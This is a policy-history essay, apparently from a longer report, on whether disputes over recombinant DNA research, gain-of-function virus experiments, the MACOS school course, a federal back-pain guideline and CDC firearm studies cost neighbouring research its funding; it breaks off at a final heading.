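By March 1977 members of Congress had introduced two bills to regulate recombinant DNA research, and 14 more followed over the next few years. Cook-Deegan recalls that people at the time thought a law was inevitable.

Fredrickson opposed a ban. He told the House subcommittee that the research would continue in other countries whatever Congress did, and that stopping it would prevent scientists from finding out how dangerous it was. But a committee of federal agencies that he chaired did want a law, because the NIH guidelines did not bind private companies. The committee proposed licensing laboratories and registering projects, but did not propose cutting research budgets. It also wanted the law to cover only recombinant DNA techniques. When a congressman asked about cell fusion and other ways of mixing genes, Fredrickson replied that a separate NIH committee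 was studying them. Such a law would have left most neighbouring research untouched. Congress passed none of the bills.

### Did anyone lose money?

The cost of safety was the most plausible way that other biology could have lost funding. At an earlier meeting at Asilomar, in January 1973, many scientists feared that research budgets would not cover new containment facilities. Francis Black of Yale said the cost would "inevitably reduce the number of grants available", according to Fredrickson's history. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, replied that the National Cancer Institute would have to pay for safety or declare the viruses harmless.

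Budgets for the following years show no general loss. Congress gave the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, which funds much of basic genetics, $187 million in fiscal year 1976 and $312 million in 1980. That is an increase of two-thirds, while US consumer prices rose by a little under half. The budget of the National Cancer Institute, which funded much of the tumour-virus work, grew more slowly than inflation, from $762 million to $1 billion. But it had grown extremely fast after the National Cancer Act of 1971, so a slowdown was likely even without the dispute.

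Some grants could have been cut to pay for airlocks and filters without changing these totals. The totals are also consistent with slower growth in recombinant DNA research itself, and both the NIH and companies did spend more on it after the rules were relaxed in the early 1980s. But any such slowdown would have affected the contested research rather than other biology.

None of the cases here meets the test for collateral cancellation. Berg's laboratory abandoned Mertz's experiment, but the original complaint was about that experiment. The shotgun experiments and the work on harmless viral fragments are better candidates, since the rules covered them mainly because of their technique, but they were delayed or moved rather than ended. Because of the dispute, scientists lost time, convenience and sometimes priority over their rivals, and some universities lost a building project. The record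 shows no loss of funding in other fields.

### Why the research survived

One explanation is that the scientists drew a boundary before anyone else did. Berg later wrote, in a passage quoted in *Trust in Science*, that they had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". If they aimed to avoid a public debate, they failed, because Cambridge and Congress took up the issue. But by then a detailed classification existed, and politicians used it. The Cambridge council could ban P3 and P4 work and leave P1 and P2 alone because the NIH had published those categories two weeks earlier.

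This suggests that the form of the rules mattered more than who first proposed them. They applied to particular experiments, so a laboratory could lose permission for one project and continue with the rest. Research on human fetuses and embryos, which Cook-Deegan compares with recombinant DNA, had no such protection. In 1974 Congress imposed a moratorium on most research on living fetuses before or after an abortion. Later regulations barred federal money for research on human in vitro fertilisation unless an ethics board had reviewed it. The board lost its budget to a new presidential commission and closed in 1980, which left the whole field without federal funding until 1993. The comparison is imperfect because many opponents of fetal research objected on moral grounds, which no level of containment could have addressed.

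By March 1977 the NIH, the National Science Foundation, the Veterans Administration and the Department of Agriculture were also all funding recombinant DNA research, so Congress had no single office to close, as it did with Poindexter's.

Medical and commercial promise certainly helped, but much of that help came late. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974 and Genentech was founded in 1976, but neither prevented the Cambridge moratorium that summer. By 1982 the city wanted jobs and tax revenue. Gabriel Schmergel, who ran the biotechnology company Genetics Institute, recalled that Vellucci wanted the company to come but promised him in private to "roast" him at a public hearing.

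Fear of the research had also faded. A scientific meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut germ. This conclusion probably weakened the case for a federal law more than any lobbying did. If the evidence had shown that the strain was likely to become dangerous, graded rules might not have protected the research for long.

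### The questions that Asilomar left out

Critics reply that the scientists kept their funding by narrowing the debate. Yi reports that Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist who sat on the Cambridge review board, and several later historians fault the Asilomar conference for treating genetic engineering as a technical problem of laboratory safety. Its organisers left aside the ethics of altering living things, the role of business and the question of who should decide. Science for the People had sent the conference an open letter demanding public participation, but the scientists never formally discussed it. Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics* covers the dispute into the 1980s, when the NIH dismantled most of its controls.

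The criticism of the agenda is fair. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* shows that many people connected recombinant DNA with eugenics and the redesign of human beings, and a containment level does not address that worry. But a wider agenda could easily have produced wider bans. In 1976 Science for the People wanted an immediate moratorium in universities, industry and government on all splicing between organisms not known to exchange genes naturally. That would have stopped a great deal of low-risk research. Even the Cambridge review board, whose members had no scientific careers to protect, set the "philosophical issues" aside as beyond its remit.

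Historians returned to these arguments in 2025, for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar. Yi doubts that the rules restrained the commercial race to clone insulin, citing the breach in San Francisco. In *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025) draw attention to the European Molecular Biology Organization, which helped develop guidelines in the United States and Europe.

Scheffler's reassessment is the most relevant to funding, because it challenges the assumption that public involvement was bad for research. When the company Biogen looked for a US site in 1980, it chose Cambridge partly because the city had already had its dispute and set its rules. The Genetics Institute first tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 residents came to question the plan, and the city considered a complete ban. The company gave up on the site and moved to Cambridge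 in 1982.

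## What else stopped when gain-of-function research was paused?

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The public disputes have been about experiments that make viruses more harmful or easier to catch. Supporters want to know which mutations could start a pandemic, so that health agencies can watch for them in nature. Critics fear that a virus made for this purpose could escape and start one. The US government has halted funding for such work twice, in 2014 under a fairly narrow definition and in 2025 under a much broader one. Both definitions covered research that few people had objected to.

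The dispute began in 2011, when two teams with US government funding made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets, which researchers use in place of people in flu experiments. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments, and the halt lasted about a year, according to KCUR's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding*.

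Accidents in federal laboratories then revived the issue. In June 2014, a lapse at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) exposed as many as 75 scientists to anthrax. A few weeks later, Food and Drug Administration staff found 16 forgotten vials of smallpox in storage, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. Both incidents made it harder to trust that a laboratory could contain an enhanced virus, although neither involved a gain-of-function experiment.

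### What the 2014 pause covered

On 17 October 2014 the White House announced a pause in funding for some research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) had killed nearly 800 people about a decade earlier, and MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome) was still causing outbreaks. The pause applied to any project that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make one of these viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals (U.S. Government, 2014). It did not cover tests of natural viruses unless the tests were likely to have the same effect.

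This test depended on an experiment's likely result, not its purpose. It therefore applied equally to a scientist who wanted to make a virus infect mice to try out drugs and to one who wanted to see whether bird flu could spread among people.

Contractors had to stop work already under way, but the government only asked scientists with grants to stop voluntarily, according to its answers to common questions that November (U.S. Government, 2014). But NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) ruled out continuation funding as well as new grants. Because the NIH pays most of its grants in yearly instalments, a scientist who declined to stop would usually have run out of money within a year.

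The head of a funding agency could exempt research from the pause if it was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security, and NIH staff could help a scientist switch to experiments the pause didn't cover. The government planned to end the pause in less than a year by adopting a permanent policy, but this took more than three years.

### How many projects stopped?

The NIH first estimated that 18 projects might include experiments covered by the pause, and accounts often give that figure as the number affected. The agency wrote to the scientists in charge and asked them to work out whether the pause applied to them, and the U.S. Government warned that the number could change. When the pause ended, NIH director Francis Collins said it had covered 21 studies, 10 of which later received exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial,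 High-Risk Virus Research*. Five of the exemptions were for flu and five for MERS, according to TheBlaze (2017), which cited the *New York Times*.

The other 11 studies had no exemption, though some may have continued in a modified form. By either count, the pause affected a small share of the field. Shea (2014) noted in *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* that the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of the NIH that funds most of this work, had sent letters to at least 14 institutions. NIAID had issued 1,008 grants in fiscal year 2013.

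The effect on particular laboratories could still be severe. Ralph Baric, a leading coronavirus researcher at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that he quickly realised the pause would affect most of his projects. Other coronavirus laboratories used animal models, antibodies and virus strains that his group had developed, so a long halt to his work could also have slowed scientists who received no letter about the pause.

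### The MERS mice

By November 2014 MERS had infected more than 900 people and killed over a third of them. Researchers had no small animal in which to test vaccines and drugs, because the virus does not make ordinary mice ill. Several teams were trying to adapt the virus to make mice ill. They had to make it more harmful in one respect to study how to stop it, much as researchers build a hazard to measure it in some AI evaluations.

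The pause applied to these experiments because its definition covered harm to any mammal. An NIH spokesperson told NPR, in the story on WFDD, that a virus more harmful to mammals might also be more harmful to people, and that the work should wait until someone had assessed the risk. Baric replied that adapting the virus to mice made it less able to infect human cells. He added that mice don't sneeze, and said he knew of no laboratory trying to make SARS or MERS spread more easily. But he stopped the experiments when the NIH asked.

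At a meeting of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on research that could be misused, Kanta Subbarao, who worked at NIAID itself, questioned whether it was wise to stop this research during an outbreak. In November the board voted 20 to 1 for a statement in which it passed on researchers' fears about critical public health projects and asked for a fast route to exemptions, according to NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2014).

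The exemptions came in December, after coronavirus researchers defended the mouse work at a public meeting at the National Academy of Sciences. They persuaded Thomas Inglesby of the UPMC Center for Health Security, a prominent critic of the bird flu experiments. He said it seemed "reasonable and prudent" to end the moratorium for coronaviruses because nobody was trying to make SARS or MERS more contagious in people. The next day, Matthew Frieman of the University of Maryland and other scientists heard they could resume their MERS experiments in mice, according to KPBS's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014).

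The MERS mouse research nearly meets the test for collateral cancellation. The main critics had not objected to it, and it stopped because it fell under the same legal definition as the flu experiments. But it stopped for only about two months, so it was disrupted rather than cancelled.

The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a framework for reviewing such proposals one by one. Frieman was "thankful", according to WNYC's *NIH Lifts Ban On Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse*, and said people who worked on these viruses had faced much uncertainty. His own exemption, by then three years old, had apparently not ended that uncertainty. Fouchier, who had not applied for an exemption in 2014, hoped to revive NIH-funded work that had been on hold for years.

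### Did the exemptions work?

Researchers also said that the pause had stopped the monitoring of ordinary flu. Stacey Schultz-Cherry of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital told the NSABB that the letter she received from the NIH covered projects that included surveillance of circulating viruses. The government had not intended this, and by late November NIAID had written again to everyone who received an original letter to explain that surveillance and routine study of natural viruses could continue. When a journalist asked at the board's November meeting whether any surveillance was still on hold, a NIAID official declined to discuss particular projects. The evidence shows that a badly drafted letter caused a few weeks of confusion, but it does not show a lasting loss of flu surveillance.

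Supporters thought the pause was worth some disruption. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, called it "long over-due" and said he would have preferred to weigh the risks before the experiments started. David Relman of Stanford University wanted it to cover SARS and MERS because those viruses lacked only one trait of a pandemic virus, the ability to spread easily between people. But Arturo Casadevall of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine called the pause a "knee-jerk reaction", and Kawaoka complained that no rule would satisfy critics who wanted zero risk.

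The supporters have the stronger argument on coronaviruses. The exemptions went to the work with the clearest public health purpose, and a leading critic agreed with them. Two months is a modest delay given a risk that could, at worst, have killed millions. But the government could have avoided most of that delay. A definition limited to transmission between people, or a list of exemptions written before the letters went out, would have left the mouse research out of the pause from the start. The graded rules that followed Asilomar, by contrast, had let most recombinant DNA experiments proceed without needing an exemption.

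### The Wuhan experiments that the pause let through

Critics of gain-of-function research also think the 2014 boundary was badly drawn, but they think it covered too little. Their main example is a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China.

On 28 May 2016 NIAID (2016) wrote to EcoHealth that its grant might include research subject to the pause. EcoHealth had said in its latest progress report that the Wuhan laboratory had built two hybrid viruses from bat viruses related to SARS. It now wanted to test them and to build similar hybrids with MERS. EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, replied that the first hybrids were only "SARS-like" and that the MERS hybrids were very unlikely to cause disease.

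An informal committee of NIH scientists considered this reply by email. One branch chief concluded that the SARS-like viruses were "technically not covered by the pause". She saw more potential for gain of function in the MERS hybrids, but thought Daszak had promised adequate safeguards. Her colleagues raised no objection before the decision, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, based on records the group obtained by suing the NIH. On 7 July the agency let the experiments proceed, provided that EcoHealth would stop and report at once if a hybrid grew much faster than expected.

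One of the SARS-like hybrids later proved far more infectious than the original virus in mice with human genes, and at times it exceeded the agreed limit. Richard Ebright of Rutgers University, a longstanding critic, says the NIH approved the work "in clear violation of the Pause". Daszak and Anthony Fauci, then head of NIAID, testified to Congress that the experiments did not meet the definition. The hybrids were too different genetically from the virus that caused COVID-19 to have produced it. Nobody has proved whether the pandemic began naturally or with a laboratory leak.

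Many critics are partly right that the decision showed the definition was too narrow, because officials did not specify whether a "SARS virus" included its relatives in bats. But MERS was plainly on the list, and officials allowed those hybrids because they accepted a forecast that the hybrids would be harmless, so a longer list of viruses would not have changed the outcome. The more serious weakness was the "reasonably anticipated" test, which gave scientists a reason to predict that nothing would happen. Baric openly intended to make a virus worse for mice, so his work stopped. EcoHealth was testing whether its hybrids were dangerous, said it expected them not to be, and continued. An independent reviewer might have questioned that forecast, but the NIH relied mostly on EcoHealth's own assurances.

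### From EcoHealth to the surveillance networks

EcoHealth narrowly escaped the pause in 2016 but later lost its federal funding. After the pandemic began, the first Trump administration tried to cancel the grant. The NIH later extended it, but in 2024 HHS suspended it over EcoHealth's supervision of the Wuhan work and its failure to immediately stop the mouse experiment and report the result. In 2025 the department barred EcoHealth and Daszak from federal funding for at least five years. EcoHealth dismissed Daszak and then dissolved. This was not collateral damage, because EcoHealth's project was the contested one and the complaint about its reporting was specific and serious.

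The Centers for Research in Emerging Infectious Diseases (CREID) are a harder case. The NIH set up this network of ten centres in 2020, with $82 million over five years, to study new and returning infections around the world. In May 2025 the agency told the centres that the network was "unsafe for Americans and not a good use of taxpayer funding", according to STAT's *NIH cuts weakened network primed to respond to outbreaks like Ebola*.

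EcoHealth had run one of the ten. A second was also caught up in the argument over the pandemic's origin, because critics accused one of its leaders, Kristian Andersen, of playing down a possible laboratory leak to win the $9 million grant. Kaiser's *Pandemic vaccine research canned* suggests that these links may have made the whole network vulnerable.

The other centres did varied work, much of it on detecting outbreaks early. One, under the University of California, Davis, looked for viruses passing from animals to people at the edges of forests in the Congo and Amazon basins, according to GHTC's *NIH’s termination of the CREID network ended EpiCenter* (2026). Another, under Washington University in St. Louis, tracked patterns of symptoms and developed rapid tests with partners in Ethiopia, Nepal and elsewhere, according to GHTC's *NIH’s termination of the CREID network ended CREID-ESP*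 (2026). A third, led by the University of Washington, linked laboratories in Africa, Asia, the Middle East and South America that were working on treatments and other defences against new viruses, according to GHTC's *NIH’s termination of the CREID network ended UWARN* (2026).

The West African centre had a pilot project on how hantavirus passes from rodents to people. In the spring of 2026, health officials in six US states were watching for cases after a hantavirus outbreak on a ship, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Hantavirus outbreak research* (2026). A pilot study of transmission from rodents might not have helped much on a ship, though the timing made the closure look foolish. A better-supported complaint is that the centres could not help when both Ebola and hantavirus broke out that year.

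EcoHealth may be the reason that the other centres closed, since they shared a programme with it and the word "unsafe" fits the suspicion that followed the Wuhan dispute. But there are other good explanations. The NIH was changing how it paid for all foreign collaborations, which would probably have disrupted the network anyway. The closure was also one of several cuts to work on COVID-19 and pandemic preparedness, including programmes with no link to EcoHealth. Scientific American's *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'* reports that NIAID has been told to stop using the phrase, which suggests that officials opposed the whole field.

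Five-year awards from 2020 were close to expiring in mid-2025, so much of what the centres lost was probably the chance to renew them. EcoHealth's membership may have influenced which network closed first, but it is hard to show that the network would have survived without EcoHealth.

### The 2025 order and the tuberculosis grants

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "dangerous gain-of-function research". It banned federal funding for such work in China and other "countries of concern", and suspended that funding elsewhere until the government had written a new policy. The order applied to any infectious agent or toxin, whereas the 2014 pause had named three groups of viruses. The order's list of forbidden results included drug resistance and evasion of diagnostic tests.

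Two days later, NIH stopped accepting applications for this kind of research, according to its *Implementation Update* (2025). In June, NIH (2025) announced that it would terminate or suspend existing projects that met the definition and would not consider requests for exceptions. It also told every institution it funded to check its own projects by 30 June for any the agency had missed.

The NIH's own search led to a dispute inside NIAID. Staff listed projects that could fall under the order, then removed those they judged not dangerous. The NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, overruled them and ordered a temporary pause for the full list. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a public post in which the NIH defended this decision and called the staff's assessment inappropriate. The staff's approach was similar to the one the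 NIH had required in 2014, when NIAID assessed projects case by case using the results of earlier studies.

The NIH suspended more than 40 awards, and in a letter to the White House Memoli flagged another 172 for possible suspension. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among those suspended, more than early press reports had found. The group also cites a *Washington Post* report that Memoli had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH reviewers considered safe.

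Tuberculosis kills more people than any other disease caused by a single infectious agent, and antibiotic resistance often makes it hard to treat. Most of the suspended studies used common laboratory methods to find the genes that help tuberculosis bacteria resist drugs, survive treatment or evade the immune system. Others aimed to weaken the bacteria. Officials had flagged 12 of the 22 studies under the clause on resistance, which could apply to almost any experiment that changes a gene to see whether a drug still works.

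These grants are the best example of unrelated research being harmed by the gain-of-function dispute. The tuberculosis studies they funded had nothing to do with the ferret experiments or the Wuhan laboratory. The studies had passed peer review and biosafety checks, but they stopped because of a definition that officials had written with other research in mind. Most would presumably have continued otherwise, since they already had funding. Their final outcome is still unknown because a suspended award can resume. In July 2025 the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) wrote to the NIH's director on behalf of 40 organisations to protest that the suspensions made the country more vulnerable to infectious disease.

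The case for the order is that the old system relied on scientists and their funders to recognise danger, and they failed to do so in Wuhan. If officials cannot trust their staff's judgement, it makes some sense to pause everything that might qualify and sort it out afterwards. But this is reasonable only if the sorting is quick, and the sorting did not happen quickly.

### Where the policy stands in late 2026

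The replacement policy was due in 2025 but is dated 20 July 2026. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) presents it as the first explicit, government-wide ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven results, if the work could also seriously harm society. The results include making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or more resistant to treatment.

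Work that only has the potential for such a result can go ahead if an independent review body first concludes that it falls outside the ban. "Potential" excludes outcomes that experts consider possible but highly unlikely. The policy also does not prohibit developing essential medical products. These provisions could let much of the tuberculosis research resume and restore some of the case-by-case judgement that the NIH abandoned in 2025.

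However, the penalties create a new danger for adjacent work. If a scientist breaks the rules, the government may treat the violation as the university's own. It can withdraw the university's current funding and bar it from federal life sciences money for up to five years. A mistake on one project could in principle end research across a campus, so universities have a strong reason to report or drop borderline work, regardless of its actual risk.

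ASM (2026) supports strong oversight but says the policy defines its categories so broadly that it could hinder outbreak response. Even some scientists who want tighter rules worry that its vague wording will add to the confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspended projects on hold until the review body exists and agencies have issued detailed guidance. The policy gives two different deadlines for that guidance, 120 days in one passage and 180 in another. The first fell on 17 November 2026 and the second falls on 16 January 2027, about a year and a half after the tuberculosis suspensions.

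## What happens to an agency when one of its products gives offence?

A legal definition tied the tuberculosis grants to the gain-of-function dispute. In other cases, the only link between a disputed project and the rest of the portfolio is the agency that funds them. One course or report angers people, and they try to cut the agency's budget. This happened to three US agencies between 1975 and 1996, over a school course, a medical guideline and research on guns. All three agencies survived, but each gave up most work of the kind that had caused offence.

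### A course for ten-year-olds

"Man: A Course of Study" (MACOS) was a one-year social studies course, usually for the fifth grade. The Education Development Center, a non-profit organisation in Massachusetts, developed it with money from the National Science Foundation (NSF). Pupils compared humans with salmon, herring gulls and baboons. They then studied the traditional life of the Netsilik, an Inuit people of the Canadian Arctic, largely through films. The publisher estimated that about 1,700 schools in 47 states used the course, according to GAO's *Administration of the Science Education Project "Man: A Course of Study"* (1975).

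Some of the films showed hunters butchering seals on the ice and children stoning a snared gull to death. The course also covered wife-sharing and the abandonment of old people who could no longer keep up. Stever (2002), who was the NSF's director at the time, writes in *In War and Peace* that the material was faithful to Netsilik life but a serious misjudgement of what to show young children.

Parents in Phoenix objected to the course, and a Baptist minister in Lake City, Florida, got it removed from his county's schools. John Conlan, a Republican congressman from Arizona, then took up the cause in Washington. NEPC's *Defunding the Common Core* lists his main complaints. He thought the course promoted un-American values and used manipulative teaching methods. He also said the NSF was competing unfairly with private publishers by helping schools adopt it. The last complaint was the most dangerous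 to the agency, because the NSF helped schools adopt many of its other courses too.

### How much money was at stake?

By 1975, the NSF had spent about $196 million on 53 school curriculum projects. MACOS had received a little over $7.4 million of this, or just under 4%. According to a later GAO report, *Curriculum Case Studies Are of Questionable Quality but Helped Precollege Curriculum Activities* (Staats, 1977), the NSF had spent about $106 million on developing 54 projects and about $88 million on "implementation", such as training teachers to use the new materials. Senator Edward Kennedy, who defended the NSF, put curriculum programmes at only 0.6% of its budget.

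MACOS had been on sale since 1970, so it was too late for Congress to stop its development, but Congress could stop the NSF from helping more schools to use it. For fiscal year 1976 Congress curtailed money for implementing school courses in general, and the NSF made no plans to ask for such programmes again.

This affected courses that had nothing to do with the Netsilik. MACOS had received about $2.3 million in implementation grants, while an elementary science course had received $6.7 million and a high school chemistry course $4.6 million. Apart from some criticism of evolution in a biology course, Stever recalls little controversy over the NSF's other curricula, so training for chemistry teachers probably lost its funding because it shared a programme with MACOS.

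But the case has two weaknesses. Conlan's complaint about unfair competition applied to the chemistry course as much as to MACOS, so the training was itself partly a target. Funding was also already falling. A Senate report, filed with the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Authorizing Appropriations to the National Science Foundation* (1975), shows the NSF's main science education line falling from $67.7 million in fiscal year 1974 to an estimated $61.2 million in 1975. The administration requested only $50 million in new money for 1976, before the House had debated MACOS. The report attributed the reduction to overall budget priorities.

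The NSF's authorisation for 1976, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 94-86* (1975), does not mention MACOS, although popular accounts, including Hoff (1999), *The Race to Space Rocketed NSF Into Classrooms*, often say that Congress voted to end funding for the course itself. The law required developers and distributors of NSF-funded courses to let parents inspect the materials. It also authorised $75.1 million for two categories of science education, well above the administration's request, although these categories do not exactly match those in the request and an authorisation provides no money. Congress was evidently willing to support science education in general, even while it was angry about this course.

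### The amendment that covered every grant

For a few months in 1975 the dispute threatened the whole NSF. In the House debate on the agency's 1976 budget, Conlan proposed that Congress review its curriculum projects. The House rejected this by 215 votes to 196. But it approved a much broader amendment from Robert Bauman of Maryland, which would have required the NSF to submit every proposed grant to Congress and wait 30 days before awarding it.

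The National Science Board, which sets the NSF's policies, unanimously opposed the amendment. The agency was assessing more than 24,000 proposals a year, about a million pages of technical material. Congress had no practical way to review them, but any member could have picked out a grant with a silly title and ridiculed it. The House and Senate negotiators dropped the amendment.

Stever credits the National Science Foundation's (NSF) allies in Congress, who ordered tough investigations of the agency and then defended it when the findings were mostly favourable. The NSF's budget reached $792 million in fiscal year 1977, $180 million more than in 1973. The scandal did not reduce the research budget, although inflation offset much of the increase, according to the agency's own short history.

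### Did peer review bring the course down?

By May 1975 Conlan was demanding the full text of an outside expert's review of another project, the Individualized Science Instructional System (ISIS). ISIS was a set of short, self-contained science courses for high schools, then being developed at Florida State University. Stever refused, saying that the NSF had promised its reviewers confidentiality. His assistant complained in a letter that Conlan had "shifted from the content question to the process".

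Conlan was right to be suspicious. GAO found that an NSF memo had described all the reviewers of the first ISIS proposal as recommending funding, which was not justified for three of them. Staats then looked at five curriculum projects and found inaccurate summaries of reviews in four, including ISIS and MACOS. He called it negligent of the NSF not to check the original reviews even after members of Congress asked about them. An internal NSF study had also left out the ISIS problem, and GAO could not tell whether officials had hidden it or lost track of it in the rush to finish.

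Stever tells a similar story about MACOS. A programme officer reported that all 11 reviewers supported a grant, when eight supported it, one was neutral and two were against. She told Stever that her supervisors had wanted a perfect case. Stever may have confused MACOS with ISIS, since the three unsupportive reviewers match GAO's finding about ISIS.

*From Progressive Innovation to Peer Review Scandal*, a 2026 conference paper, uses the misreported reviews to challenge the usual history, in which the Christian right destroyed a progressive course. It argues that MACOS was a Cold War project to promote Western ideals, and that its creators exaggerated how innovative it was. It also argues that the NSF withdrew its support to avert a scandal over peer review rather than to quiet conservative critics.

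The paper is probably right that criticism of its peer review frightened the NSF more than the complaints about the seal films did. The agency could give up a fifth-grade course without much harm, but its claim to public money for physics and chemistry rested on expert review. However, the two explanations are hard to separate. Conlan looked for flaws in the review process because he disliked the course, and without the conservative campaign the misleading summaries might have stayed in the files. The critics attacked because of their values, and the NSF conceded so much partly because its records were poor.

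### What became of ISIS and later courses?

ISIS kept its funding at first. The NSF had awarded it about $4.1 million by December 1976 and expected to spend $6.4 million in all. Jack Hassard, who wrote materials for ISIS, recalls in the NEPC article that the project's director learned in 1977 that its funding would be reduced and would include nothing for teacher training. Hassard blames the MACOS controversy, which is plausible for the teacher training because Congress had already turned against such training. But ISIS also had its own problems, including the misreported reviews and parents' complaints about its units on human reproduction. ISIS was damaged, but it does not clearly meet the test for collateral cancellation.

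The NSF also made new courses harder to start. It promised not to fund any major curriculum project without a systematic study of whether schools needed it. Developers would have to compete for small awards to build prototypes, and independent evaluators would follow their progress. These were sensible reforms. According to GAO, only three of the 35 outside reviewers of MACOS had been potential users, such as teachers and school administrators.

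That finding gives some support to the education historian Diane Ravitch, who told Hoff that NSF courses failed because academics wrote them with too little help from teachers and ordinary citizens. Peter Dow, who led the work on MACOS, instead blamed right-wing attacks for making school districts nervous enough to let the course fall out of use. Many of the older science courses lasted longer. In a survey for the 1976–77 school year, 41% of secondary schools were using at least one NSF-funded science programme.

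The deepest cuts came later and for a different reason. The Reagan administration tried to eliminate most of the NSF's science education work in the early 1980s because it thought schools were the responsibility of states and local districts. The agency returned to curriculum development after a 1983 federal report, *A Nation at Risk*, raised new alarm about American schools.

### The back-pain guideline

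Congress created the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) in 1989 to find out which medical treatments work. The agency mainly paid for outside research but also convened expert panels to write guidelines for doctors. In December 1994 it published a guideline on acute low back problems, those lasting less than three months. The panel concluded that most patients recover within about a month whatever their doctors do. It advised against early X-rays and scans unless there were signs of a serious condition, and found that surgery helped only a small minority.

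Many spine surgeons were already angry with the agency. One of its research teams had reviewed the published studies of spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae, and found no randomised trials to support it. The North American Spine Society, a professional association, attacked the research. Sofamor Danek, a company that made screws for fusion operations, sued to stop the guideline and lost. Neil Kahanovitz, a back surgeon, founded a lobby group that pressed Congress to close the agency.

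The surgeons' timing was good because Republicans had just won control of both houses of Congress and were looking for programmes to abolish. Many of them also associated the agency with President Clinton's failed health plan. In 1995 House Republicans tried to end the agency's funding. Other medical organisations defended it, and Congress cut its budget instead.

That cut fell on an agency that mostly studied other subjects, such as heart disease, childbirth and the cost of care. The dispute over spinal surgery probably ended some of this unrelated research, but it is hard to say how much, because members of Congress who wanted a smaller government would have targeted the agency even if its panel had endorsed the surgery.

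AHCPR stopped writing guidelines in 1996, so the government no longer published documents that told surgeons when not to operate. The agency began to pay outside centres to review the evidence on a treatment, and left medical societies and insurers to decide what doctors should do about it. In 1999 Congress renamed it the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which took the word "policy" out of its title. It continued to support the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that makes recommendations on screening and other preventive care.

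### The CDC's firearm studies

The National Center for Injury Prevention and Control, part of the CDC, studies injuries from causes such as car crashes, falls, fires and violence. In 1993 Arthur Kellermann and colleagues published a study that the CDC had helped to fund. In three counties, they compared homes where someone had been killed with similar households nearby, and found that the odds of a homicide were about 2.7 times as high in homes with a gun.

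Critics replied that people in danger may buy guns for protection, so the danger could be the cause of gun ownership rather than its result. Kellermann's team had adjusted for several other risks, such as drug use and earlier violence in the home, but a study of this kind cannot rule out that explanation. The National Rifle Association, the main lobby group for gun owners, went further and accused the centre of campaigning for gun control. It had some evidence for this, because a senior CDC official had said publicly that Americans should come to see guns as they had come to see cigarettes.

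In 1996 the association's allies in Congress tried to close the whole centre. When that failed, the House cut $2.6 million from the CDC's budget, exactly what the centre had spent on firearm research the year before and roughly a twentieth of the centre's budget. House and Senate negotiators later restored the money but reserved it for traumatic brain injury research, so the centre lost its gun research but kept almost everything else.

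The spending act for 1997 added a condition named after Jay Dickey, a Republican congressman from Arkansas. Under the Dickey amendment, no injury-prevention money at the CDC "may be used to advocate or promote gun control". The amendment did not prohibit research, but it left "promote" undefined. An official could easily imagine a hostile congressman applying the word to any study that made guns look dangerous, and the loss of the $2.6 million had shown that the CDC could lose funding as a result.

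The CDC went much further than the wording required and nearly stopped funding research on guns. This is a chilling effect, in which researchers or administrators drop or reword lawful work to avoid trouble. With little federal money available, many scientists chose other subjects. The CDC continued to count gun deaths, and the Justice Department and private foundations paid for some studies, but the field stayed small for two decades. In December 2011, Congress passed a spending act that extended the restriction to the rest of the health department, including the NIH.

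Dickey came to regret the result. In 2012 he and Mark Rosenberg, who had run the injury centre during the dispute, wrote a newspaper article calling for research into gun violence. In 2018 Congress endorsed the health secretary's view that the CDC was free to do such research. In December 2019 it finally provided $25 million for fiscal year 2020, which the CDC and the NIH shared equally. The Dickey amendment was still in force, so its wording alone can't explain the long gap in funding. The CDC had also lacked a dedicated budget and some assurance that Congress would not punish it for spending the money.

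The CDC's gun research is a poor example of a portfolio losing its funding because of one controversial project. Kellermann's study drew the most criticism, but opponents objected to almost any CDC research on firearms. The centre's adjacent research on falls, fires and car crashes survived.

### What the three agencies gave up

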